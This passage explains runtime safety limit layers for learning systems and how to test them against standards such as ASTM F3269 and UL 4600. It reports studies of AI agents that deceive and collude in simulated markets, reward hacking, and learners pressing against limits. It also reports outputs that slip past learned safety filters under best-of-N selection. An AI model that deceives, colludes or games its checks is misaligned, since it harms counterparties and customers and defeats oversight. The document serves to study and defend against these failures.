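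Trading costs alone can cause losses like these. If the agent makes 20 trades a day of $50,000 each, and each trade costs 0.1 percent of its value, the agent pays $1,000 a day. Over 20 days it loses $20,000, even if prices never move.

Other harms involve no payment that a financial limit could block. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable because its website chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. Aldridge and Krawciw use the ruling as a case study. A cap on refunds would not have prevented this harm, because the chatbot paid nothing out.

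In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) measured how often language-model agents mislead each other in a simulated market. The agents ran competing vending-machine businesses for a year and could email their rivals. The researchers told them to run the business profitably and neither encouraged nor forbade deception.

A spending cap has no effect on emails that cost nothing to send. Over 20 runs with 13 models, the agents sent 2,583 emails. The study's classifier marked 12.6 percent of them as false, manipulative, collusive or threatening, and every run contained some. About 65 percent of the marked emails made a false claim, and about 21 percent involved collusion. In one collusive email, an agent asked a rival to join it in charging $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water.

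The emails went to other businesses rather than customers, and many of the false claims may have been mistakes. The agents' logged reasoning was available for 218 of the marked emails, and it confirmed a bad intention in only 33 of them. But a recipient who relies on a false statement can lose money whether or not the sender meant to deceive.

A layer could check some of these statements before an email goes out. For example, it could compare claims about payments with the ledger. The agents made 137 false claims of this kind, and they could have checked every one with their own banking tool. But the layer would need a language model to find the claims in ordinary text, and an email can mislead without stating anything false.

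*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) argues that an agent can satisfy every safety constraint and still exploit a reward that fails to capture what its designers wanted. Aldridge and Krawciw give an example with a simulated fraud detector. After retraining, the detector started to rely on a feature that stood in for a protected characteristic, such as ethnicity. It wrongly declined payments from 25 percent of legitimate customers in one group, up from 11 percent, while the rate in the other group fell to 5 percent. The overall share of declined payments stayed the same and fraud losses hardly changed, so a limit on either would not have triggered. The data are artificial, so the example does not show how common the problem is. A separate limit for each group would catch it, but only if someone had already defined the groups.

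### Many systems, each within its limits

In Wang and Saxena's simulated market, hundreds of trading agents deepened a crash while each stayed under its own position cap. Aldridge and Krawciw cite a similar case without AI agents from August 2007, when forced sales by one or more large funds caused losses at many other funds that held similar shares but had no formal connection with them.

They also simulate two agents that trade on the same public news. The chance that both lose money in the same period rises from 39.2 percent in calm conditions to 79.3 percent under stress. This is weak evidence that shared data is dangerous, because they chose the model's settings to produce those percentages. Most of the rise also comes from assuming that each agent alone loses 60 percent of the time in calm conditions and 85 percent under stress. Two independent agents with those odds would both lose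 36 percent of the time in calm conditions and 72 percent under stress.

Agents that set prices can harm customers without any crash. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) gives evidence that language-model agents avoid cutting prices partly because they expect rivals to retaliate. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents whose prompts had been tuned for profit kept prices steadier and came closer to monopoly profits, although their total profit did not change significantly. A permitted price range for each agent would not reveal this behavior, because every price could look reasonable by itself.

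A single owner can only partly protect against such effects. For example, the owner of a trading agent can set its exposure cap by assuming a larger price fall, to allow for others selling at the same time. Only someone who can observe several firms can detect the pattern. Aldridge and Krawciw therefore propose that firms disclose which outside data feeds their agents depend on.

### When the reward lies beyond the limit

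Training moves a policy towards whatever earns the most reward. If the highest reward lies just outside the permitted region, the learner will tend to operate right at the limit.

In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) rewarded a simulated drone for following a figure-eight path but set its position limits 5 percent inside the path's full extent, so perfect tracking would have broken them. A predictive safety filter corrected unsafe commands. When they trained with the filter, they also subtracted a penalty from the reward for each correction.

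The table gives the finished policies' returns, out of a possible 250.

| Training | Return with the filter | Return without it | Training steps that broke a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter and no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 82.8% |
| Filter, penalty weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 | 0.23% |
| Filter, penalty weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 0.22% |
| Filter, penalty weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 0.22% |
| Filter, penalty weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 | 0.22% |

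The drone that trained without a filter broke its limits in most training steps, and it received more reward when no filter restricted it. With the weakest penalty, the learner depended on the filter so much that it could hardly follow the path alone. A penalty weight of 10 removed this dependence on average and reduced the return only slightly. But every policy, including those with the strongest penalties, broke the limits in tests without the filter. The filter prevented all violations in the final tests while it was on. This is good evidence that reward can push a learner against a limit, but it does not show how often real tasks contain such a conflict, because the researchers built the conflict into this task.

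A learner that stays at its limit leaves no room for errors in other parts of the system. If the layer's prices are 10 percent too low, an agent at the $50,000 cap actually holds about $55,600 of shares. With the same error, an agent with a recorded position of $20,000 would still be far below the cap.

When the check is a learned model, selecting for high reward can favour outputs that the check wrongly passed. In *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) had a language model write many answers to each of 714 prompts. A learned filter removed answers it classified as unsafe, and a reward model picked the highest-scoring answer that remained. With one candidate per prompt, 9.1 percent of the answers that passed were unsafe according to a separate classifier. With 256 candidates, this rose to 13.4 percent under one reward model but fell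 to 6.8 percent under another.

Searching through more candidates was therefore dangerous only when the reward model gave high scores to unsafe answers that the filter had missed. Wachi and colleagues also prove that if such answers dominate the very highest scores, the chance of picking one approaches certainty as the number of candidates grows, however rarely the filter errs. A simple comparison with a cap avoids such classification mistakes, but a learner can still exploit a cap on the wrong quantity.

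A limit on a statistic can still allow extreme losses. Suppose the agent must keep its chance of losing more than $2,000 in a month below 1 percent. A bet that gains $500 with probability 99.5 percent and loses $99,500 with probability 0.5 percent satisfies this rule. In finance, this is called a *value at risk* limit. A related measure, *expected shortfall* (also called conditional value at risk), is the average of the worst outcomes.

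Armstrong, Brigo and Tse (2020), in *The importance of dynamic risk constraints for limited liability operators*, study traders who share in gains but care little about extreme losses. Either limit fails to restrain these traders at all if it applies only to the portfolio's final value. A strict enough limit that applies throughout the period restrains them if they can only trade the asset itself. If they can also trade options, Armstrong and colleagues argue, they can keep renewing risky options that satisfy an expected-shortfall limit at every moment. Armstrong (2017), in *Optimizing S-shaped utility and implications for risk management*, finds that limits based on a more conventional measure, which gives large losses more weight, can restrain such traders.

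These are mathematical results about traders, not experiments with learners. A learner could have the same incentive if its reward stopped falling once the account was empty. A cap on the worst-case loss would block the $99,500 bet and also stop unbounded losses on options.

### Failures with a shared cause

Suppose the learner proposes a dangerous action once in 1,000 decisions, and the layer misses a dangerous action once in 10,000. If the failures are independent, they coincide in

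1/1,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/10,000,000

of decisions. At one decision a second, this is about once in 116 days.

Now suppose that a shared sensor fails once in 100,000 decisions, causing the learner to propose something dangerous and the layer to approve it. The total rate becomes

0.0000001 + 0.00001 = 0.0000101,

which is about a hundred times worse, or once in 27 hours. As with the process plant's shared computer, making the layer's own logic more reliable would hardly help. A separate sensor for the layer would help far more, provided that the same fog or power cut doesn't disable both.

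*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) gives the general formula for two components:

P(both fail) = *p*₁*p*₂ + Cov(*F*₁, *F*₂).

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two failure rates, and *F*₁ and *F*₂ equal 1 when the respective component fails and 0 otherwise. The covariance is positive when the failures coincide more often than they would by chance. In the sensor example, the correlation between the failures is only about 0.03, which a reviewer could easily dismiss, but it raises the joint rate a hundredfold because each failure is rare by itself.

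Measured correlations can be much larger. *Harnessing Disagreement* (2026) tested two AI components of a triage system on 82,332 cases, and each was wrong in slightly under 20 percent. Independent errors would have coincided in 3.8 percent of cases, but both components were wrong in 13.4 percent. Of the dangerous underestimates, 90.6 percent occurred when the components agreed, so an alarm triggered by disagreement would have missed them.

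*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors are more correlated when the models are individually accurate, or when they share a developer or a base architecture. If a layer uses a language model as its check, replacing that model with a better one from the same company may therefore add less protection than expected from its accuracy.

Engineers have another way to argue for a low joint failure rate, if the layer is very simple. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, note that nobody can assume two software channels fail independently. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, consider a complex channel paired with one so simple and thoroughly analysed that it may contain no faults at all. The joint failure rate is then at most

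(failure rate of the complex channel) × (probability that the simple channel is imperfect).

If the learner fails once in 1,000 decisions and reviewers are 99 percent sure that the layer is perfect, the bound is one failure in 100,000 decisions. This is a hundred times weaker than the figure calculated by assuming independence, but it is easier to defend. The bound favours a layer of a few lines over one that relies on a large learned model. It does not cover the sensors, which need a separate argument.

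### False account records in TradeTrap

A trading agent depends on its account record as a vehicle depends on its sensors. In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when that record is false. They replayed a month of American share prices to two types of language-model agent, each starting with $5,000. In one test, they falsified the holdings the agents saw, while a separate record of the real trades stayed correct.

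One agent, which followed a fixed sequence of steps, kept selling because the record still showed a holding that it no longer had. The simulation allowed it to sell shares it did not own, so its real position became a growing bet against a rising market. The account fell to $1,928.82, a loss of about 61 percent, and at one point it was 92 percent below its peak. The agent's average position was 6.5 times its capital, compared with 21 percent of capital when the record was accurate.

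The other agent chose its own tools and saw a holding of zero, so it kept buying. It earned 9.8 percent, compared with 7.8 percent under normal conditions, because the share it bought happened to rise. An owner who looked only at profit would have thought the agent was doing well.

A limit layer needs its own connection to the broker, because a layer that read the falsified holdings would have treated the first agent's sales as ordinary reductions. With the correct trade record, it could have capped the bet against the shares at $5,000, so a 10 percent rise in their price would have cost $500.

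The layer should also compare the broker's figures with its own log of completed orders. If one record shows 10 shares owned and the other shows 30 shares sold short, a sale would reduce the position according to the first record and increase it according to the second, and a purchase would do the reverse. The layer should then refuse both sales and purchases and ask a person to find the error.

Correct records do not prevent every loss from false information. When Yan and colleagues put invented trades into the agents' stored history, the tool-choosing agent's return fell from 7.8 to 1.9 percent. Its average exposure was 59 percent of its capital, lower than normal, so an exposure cap would not have blocked any of its trades. The tests covered one month and left out trading costs, so the exact losses may differ in other markets.

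### Pressure to loosen a limit

A limit chosen for the worst case will also block useful work, as Mohammadi's shared budget did after the price jump.

The staff who run the system see the cost of blocked work every day, but the losses a limit prevents never appear in the accounts. They therefore always have a reason to ask for a looser limit, and a long period without accidents makes the request look reasonable.

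The test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 shows how this pressure can affect a design. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Uber's software suppressed hard braking for one second after detecting a hazard, because of concerns about false alarms. At 40 miles an hour, a car travels about 18 metres in that second. The car maker's automatic emergency braking was also off while Uber's software was driving. The board named the distracted safety driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, but the braking delay left the car less time to slow down.

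Loosening an alarm can delay detection and cause missed changes, even when nothing goes wrong immediately. Aldridge and Krawciw calculate these effects for a monitor that checks their simulated fraud detector for changes in behaviour. Raising the trigger from three standard deviations to four increased the average delay before an alarm from 18 batches of payments to 35. At five standard deviations, the monitor missed one change in five.

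With a better model, a system can often do more useful work without taking more risk. If a wet road halves a car's braking rate, its stopping distance doubles, for example from 25 metres to 50. A car that cannot tell wet roads from dry ones must always allow 50 metres. If it can measure grip reliably, it needs the longer distance only in the wet. Oh and colleagues prove that a filter that blocks only what it must does not lower the best return that safe behaviour can achieve, which supports this approach. However, the limit then holds only if the grip sensor works.

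Limits can also be graded. Pranger and Könighofer trained a learner to cross a slippery grid without sliding into lava, using shields that allowed a risk of 1 percent or 0.1 percent per action. The threshold determined how far the learner had to stay from the lava, and both versions earned high rewards early with few accidents. The trading agent's owner could let it hold up to $40,000 without approval, require approval between $40,000 and $50,000, and block anything higher. This relieves pressure on the lower limit while the upper one stays fixed.

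*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) goes further and suggests gradually removing the shield as the learner's own policy becomes safe. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues' results are evidence against doing this on real equipment, since even their most heavily penalised policies broke the limits without the filter.

When a harmless action needs to exceed a hard limit, granting a logged exception is safer than raising the limit. Aldridge and Krawciw recommend logged exceptions to restrictions on the data a firm sends to outside AI suppliers, with a separate justification for each exception and the permitted data fields specified in advance. For a trade, the record could include the order, the amount and an expiry time.

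The log also gives the owner evidence about whether the limit is too tight, but the owner needs many exceptions to justify a permanent change. If 40 exceptions in a row cause no harm, the rate of harmful ones could still be as high as 7 percent at 95 percent confidence, assuming the cases are independent and similar. People also tend to approve the exceptions that look safest, so the actions they refuse may be more dangerous than the ones they approve.

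## Testing the limit layer and judging the safety claim

An owner needs evidence that a limit layer will work when the learning component outputs a dangerous action. Such outputs may be rare, so the system can run normally for months without testing the layer. A reviewer can get better evidence in six steps.

1. *State the claim*, with the conditions it depends on.
2. *Prove the check correct*, or test it on every possible input.
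3. *Replace the learner* with a program that proposes the most dangerous actions it can.
4. *Inject faults* into the sensors, timing and connections.
5. *Exercise the fallback* from the hardest states in which it may have to take over.
6. *Watch the interventions* once the system is in service.

### Writing a claim that a test can disprove

"The trading agent's exposure never exceeds $50,000" is a natural claim, but the cap on orders does not make it true. If the agent buys $50,000 of shares and the price rises by 2 percent, its exposure is $51,000 without any new order. The layer can support a narrower claim, that no order takes exposure above $50,000 at the latest price, provided that:

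- every order passes through the layer
- the broker's record of holdings is correct and includes unfilled orders
- the price is at most five seconds old
- only the owner can change the cap.

The reviewer can then try to break each condition, for example by sending an order with an old key to see whether the broker accepts it.

### What a proof covers

If *h* is the value of current holdings and unfilled purchases, and *o* is the value of a new purchase, the check must pass the order only when *h* + *o* ≤ 50,000. In whole dollars, with *h* up to $50,000 and *o* up to $100,000, there are about 5 billion combinations, and a computer testing 10 million a second can try them all in about eight minutes. A grayscale image of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 brightness levels has 256¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, so nobody can test a camera-based learner this way.

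A proof can replace the exhaustive test, but it applies to a mathematical description of the program, which may differ from the program that runs. Suppose the software stores amounts in cents as signed 32-bit integers, which can represent at most about $21.47 million. An order for $21.5 million can wrap round to a negative number, which the check would approve.

A price feed can cause a similar error by returning "not a number", the value computers use for an undefined result. Checking whether this value is greater than 50,000 gives "false", so a program that rejects an order only when the total is greater than 50,000 would let it through. A proof about ordinary numbers covers neither case, so the reviewer should also test the finished program with extreme and invalid values.

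In the taxiing demonstration, Cofer's team used formal specifications to generate the software that selects a position monitor and slows or halts the aircraft. They also generated proofs that the software is correct. Such proofs cannot show that a GPS reading is right or that the brakes will respond in time, so tests have to cover the sensors, the timing, the hardware and the model's accuracy.

### A hostile learner and broken parts

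A competent learner seldom triggers its risk limits, so Cofer used deliberately poorly trained networks, including one that was trained only on afternoon images and had to steer at noon. A program written to cause a breach is a harsher test. It could replace the trading agent and send two $30,000 orders at the same instant, orders with negative quantities, or thousands of retries.

The program should also look for the worst actions the layer permits. For the car approaching an obstacle at 20 m/s, the calculated threshold for taking over was 54.35 metres, assuming the brakes respond at once. A hostile program would accelerate until the last permitted moment. If the brakes actually take 0.3 seconds to respond, the car hits the obstacle at about 8 m/s. Tests with a careful learner that always slows down 100 metres away would never reveal this mistake.

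The next tests break the things on which the layer depends.

| Fault | How to inject it | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Old reading | Keep sending the last price or camera image | The layer refuses new risk once the reading is too old |
| Plausible but wrong reading | Shift a distance sensor by two metres, or alter one record of holdings | The layer detects a conflict with a second source |
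| Late or missing message | Delay the learner's proposals, then cut the connection | The fallback takes over by the deadline |
| Repeated message | Send the same order twice | The layer rejects the second or counts both |
| Failure of the layer | Stop its program or cut its power | No proposal reaches the equipment, and the equipment goes to a safe state |

Timing tests need many repetitions. In the pendulum experiment by Nesti and colleagues, all 10,000 measured replies from the network met the 4-millisecond deadline. If the measurements were independent, this shows with 95 percent confidence only that fewer than about 0.03 percent of replies are late. At 250 commands a second, a rate of 0.03 percent would mean one late reply about every 13 seconds. The pendulum's monitor checks for late replies, but a design without that check would need stronger evidence.

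The fallback needs its own tests because it may go unused for months. The reviewer should start it from the edge of its recoverable region, in the worst conditions the safety claim covers, and check that control returns smoothly. About 300 successes in a row support a failure rate below 1 in 100 at 95 percent confidence. The F-16's ground-collision system performed 1,670 automatic recoveries in testing, which are much stronger evidence than the same number of uneventful flights.

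### Three million hours without a failure

Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour and its failures are independent. The chance of seeing none in *T* hours is

e^(−λ*T*).

For a rate of one per million hours, this chance falls to 5 percent when *T* reaches ln(20) × 1,000,000, or about 3 million hours. A failure-free test of that length therefore supports a rate below one per million hours at 95 percent confidence. One machine would need 342 years, and 1,000 machines would need 125 days. If one failure occurs during the test, the required test time rises to 4.7 million hours.

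The usual target for failures that could destroy an airliner is fewer than one per billion flight hours. Verifying that target through testing alone would take 3 billion flight hours, or 342 years of continuous flight by 1,000 aircraft.

Both assumptions are hard to meet. Hours on dry roads provide little evidence about driving in snow, and 1,000 cars in one city may all encounter the same snowstorm on the same day. A change to the software can also make earlier hours irrelevant. If the system is retrained daily, as at the chiller plant, a failure-free day supports only the claim that that day's version fails less than once every eight hours on average.

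This is the statistical argument for proving a small limit layer correct instead of testing a large learner. The proof remains valid when the learner is retrained. Sensors and brakes still need statistical evidence, but engineers can test them separately and keep the results when the learner changes.

Hours also don't measure how well the layer stops dangerous proposals. If the learner made only 30 dangerous proposals in 3 million hours and the layer blocked them all, the layer could still miss up to 10 percent of such proposals. The reviewer should count dangerous proposals as well as hours.

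### Measuring interventions

Suppose a reviewer examines 10,000 proposals, of which 100 were dangerous. The layer blocked 98 of those and also blocked 294 safe ones.

- The *missed-intervention rate* is 2 out of 100 dangerous proposals, or 2 percent.
- The *needless-intervention rate* is 294 out of 9,900 safe proposals, or about 3 percent.
- Of the layer's 392 interventions, 75 percent were needless.

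The layer made the right decision 97 percent of the time. A layer that never blocked anything would score 99 percent, so overall accuracy is a useless measure here.

The report to the owner should also include the number and size of actual breaches, the delay and the performance lost. The longest delay matters more than the average, and delay should be measured from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery. The team can measure lost performance by running the same learner in a simulator with and without the layer. Judging blocked proposals also requires a simulator, because nobody can observe what they would have done.

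The number of interventions alone can be misleading.

| Pattern in the log | Possible cause | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Few interventions | Good learner | Its proposals stay well inside sensible limits |
| Few interventions | Loose limits | Losses or near misses occur without any intervention |
| Few interventions | Broken check | A deliberately bad test proposal gets through |
| Sudden rise | Changed conditions | Weather, prices or demand changed first |
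| Sudden rise | New version of the learner | The old version makes fewer bad proposals from the same inputs |
| Sudden rise | Faulty sensor | A second sensor disagrees |

If a layer normally intervenes 20 times a day and the interventions are independent, most days will have between 11 and 29. A day with 40 needs an explanation, but it may be as simple as an agent retrying one blocked order 25 times. For each intervention, the log should record the proposed action, the measurements, the limit and the version of the learner, so that a reviewer can group related interventions and replay them.

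### A NASA evaluation of runway tracking

In *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, He and Schumann used a flight simulator to compare two trained networks that guide an uncrewed aircraft along a runway. The network estimates the aircraft's distance and angle from the centreline using images from a wing-mounted camera, and a simple controller steers. Their test software used earlier results to select the most informative conditions to test, instead of selecting them at random.

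The first network was generally accurate but slightly biased on one side of the centreline. The second did better there but made substantial errors when the aircraft was far to the other side. The complete system steered satisfactorily with either network because the controller tolerated their errors. But when the researchers simulated dirt on the camera lens, the first network failed for some dirt positions. The second was less accurate overall but less sensitive to dirt.

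They used these results to design a monitor that switches to whichever network suits the conditions, or to a conventional fallback if neither does. In one example, the monitor changes networks only after the image has stayed blurred for 10 seconds and the new network has been inactive for at least 20 seconds, which prevents rapid switching. At a taxiing speed of 5 m/s, however, the aircraft would travel 50 metres in those 10 seconds, so such a delay is suitable for adjusting performance but not for responding to an emergency.

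Each simulated run took about three minutes, so a simulator running all day could complete 480 runs. Simulating 3 million hours of taxiing would take 60 million runs. Choosing informative conditions is therefore sensible, but the failures found this way are not a random sample, so they do not give a failure rate for normal use. He and Schumann show where each network is weak, but they do not report how often the complete monitor misses a danger or intervenes needlessly. An approval would need both rates.

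### What ASTM F3269 requires

The standard closest to this whole design is ASTM International's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269-21. It covers uncrewed aircraft that contain functions nobody can certify in the usual way, and it may also apply to parts of crewed aircraft. ASTM lists this edition as active.

The standard calls the learning component a *complex function* and surrounds it with four trusted parts: an input manager that checks the data, a safety monitor that detects misbehaviour, a recovery function that acts as the fallback, and a switch that selects which output the aircraft uses. The standard requires the designer to define bounds that keep the aircraft safe, and a threshold inside those bounds at which recovery begins. If the aircraft leaves the bounds, that counts as a failure of the whole arrangement.

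The designer must also calculate where the protection works. If *D*ₘ contains the conditions in which at least one monitor can detect misbehaviour, and *D*ᵣ contains those in which at least one recovery function can keep the aircraft safe, the coverage is

*D*ₘ ∩ *D*ᵣ,

the conditions that belong to both. Suppose a drone's monitor works from 10 to 120 metres above the ground, but its parachute needs at least 40 metres to open. The coverage is 40 to 120 metres, and the standard does not allow the designer to rely on the arrangement below that. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, which explains the draft of this edition, add that the monitor must be able to trigger a recovery function *suitable* for the situation. Having one of each is not enough.

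Other requirements closely match the reviewer's tests. The designer must measure delays from the sensor to the completed recovery, prevent harmful jolts during switching, and detect failures in the trusted parts. ASTM also recommends specifying an acceptable false-alarm rate and warns against using the arrangement to make up for a badly designed complex function.

A safety assessment determines how rigorously engineers must develop the trusted parts. Nagarajan and colleagues say that these parts need the same level of assurance that the function they protect would otherwise have needed. The standard is meant to let builders upgrade the complex function with little recertification. It does not set a numerical failure rate for every aircraft, and it leaves the integration of hardware and software to other processes. A builder could therefore follow the standard's design and still have most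 of the testing left to do.

### UL 4600 and the safety case

UL 4600 covers vehicles and other moving products that operate without human supervision. It requires a *safety case*, which UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) defines as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. The latest edition is the third, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023).

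A safety case for a limit layer might start with the claim that the car always stops before an obstacle. Supporting claims would cover the sensors, the proof of the check, the brakes and the reaction time, each with its own evidence. UL 4600 lists topics that the case must address, from risk analysis and testing to maintenance. But UL sets no acceptable level of risk and no pass/fail criteria for safety, and it says the requirements are necessary but may not be sufficient, so conforming to the standard does not establish that a vehicle is safe enough to release.

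Its most useful requirement for a limit layer is the *safety performance indicator*. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) describes this as a measurement with a threshold, tied to a claim in the safety case. For the car, the claim could be that the fallback brakes at 5 m/s² or more. If the car records only 4.5 m/s² during an intervention, that claim is false even if nobody was hurt. Counting only collisions would miss this. The takeover threshold should rise from 54.35 to 59.25 metres to account for the weaker braking.

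### Aviation guidance on machine learning

Aviation regulators have published a lot of guidance on machine learning, but much of it is still in draft. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) describes a framework that grades systems from Level 0, which only processes information, to Level 3, which may operate with little or no human intervention. It suggests that authorities ask what a system should not be used for, whether the evidence covers abnormal conditions, and how the operator will detect declining performance after approval.

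In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reports that a second proposal, for particular areas of aviation, was due in 2026. EASA published its latest technical guidance, Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper, in June 2026. According to EASA, it adds reinforcement learning and Level 3 to the earlier guidance. Comments closed on 12 August.

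The international standard for developing aircraft systems with machine learning, ED-324/ARP6983, is also unfinished. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), which are writing it, were aiming for June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* now lists it as still a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026.

The US FAA published a roadmap for AI safety in 2024. Its 2026 report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, examined runtime monitoring among other methods and still called for new AI-specific standards and certification processes.

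An FAA-sponsored study shows what an argument for a very critical system might look like. Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, consider a hypothetical system that uses three cameras to align an aircraft with the runway after landing. They assign it level A, the most demanding level of design assurance. Their argument has to establish three properties, which also work well as questions about a limit layer:

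- *Intent.* Do the written requirements describe what people need? A cap on the number of orders would fail here if the owner needs to limit losses.
- *Correctness.* Does the finished system meet those requirements in all foreseeable conditions?
- *Innocuity.* Is everything else in the system harmless? A start-up option that disables the check would fail here, even if the check itself is perfect.

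The study is research, not FAA policy, and its arguments currently cover networks trained on labelled examples. A builder who uses reinforcement learning would have to adapt those arguments.

### When a safety case becomes paperwork

A team can write a long, orderly safety case after deciding that the system is safe. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review of the loss of a British Nimrod patrol aircraft, in which 14 people died, found that the people preparing the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe and that the work became largely a paperwork exercise. A safety case for a limit layer can go wrong in the same way, especially if the team treats a correct proof as evidence that the sensors and the limits are right.

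A reviewer can respond by asking for things that are hard to produce without doing the work:

- *A failed test and the change that followed.* A team that has tested seriously will almost certainly have some.
- *A live demonstration.* The reviewer should choose the fault on the day, and the test should use the same route to the equipment as normal operation.
- *Proof that the tested version is the running version.* The digests of the program and the limit file should match those in the test record.
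- *The complete intervention log*, including needless interventions and periods when the layer was off, so that the reviewer can recalculate the rates.
- *A stopping rule for each important assumption.* The owner should name the measurement that would show the assumption is false, and the person who must then stop or restrict the system.

Assessment under UL 4600 can include both self-assessment and independent assessment, but a team that has spent two years on a product has a strong incentive to accept weak evidence. Someone outside the team should therefore choose at least some of the tests and have the authority to delay the release.
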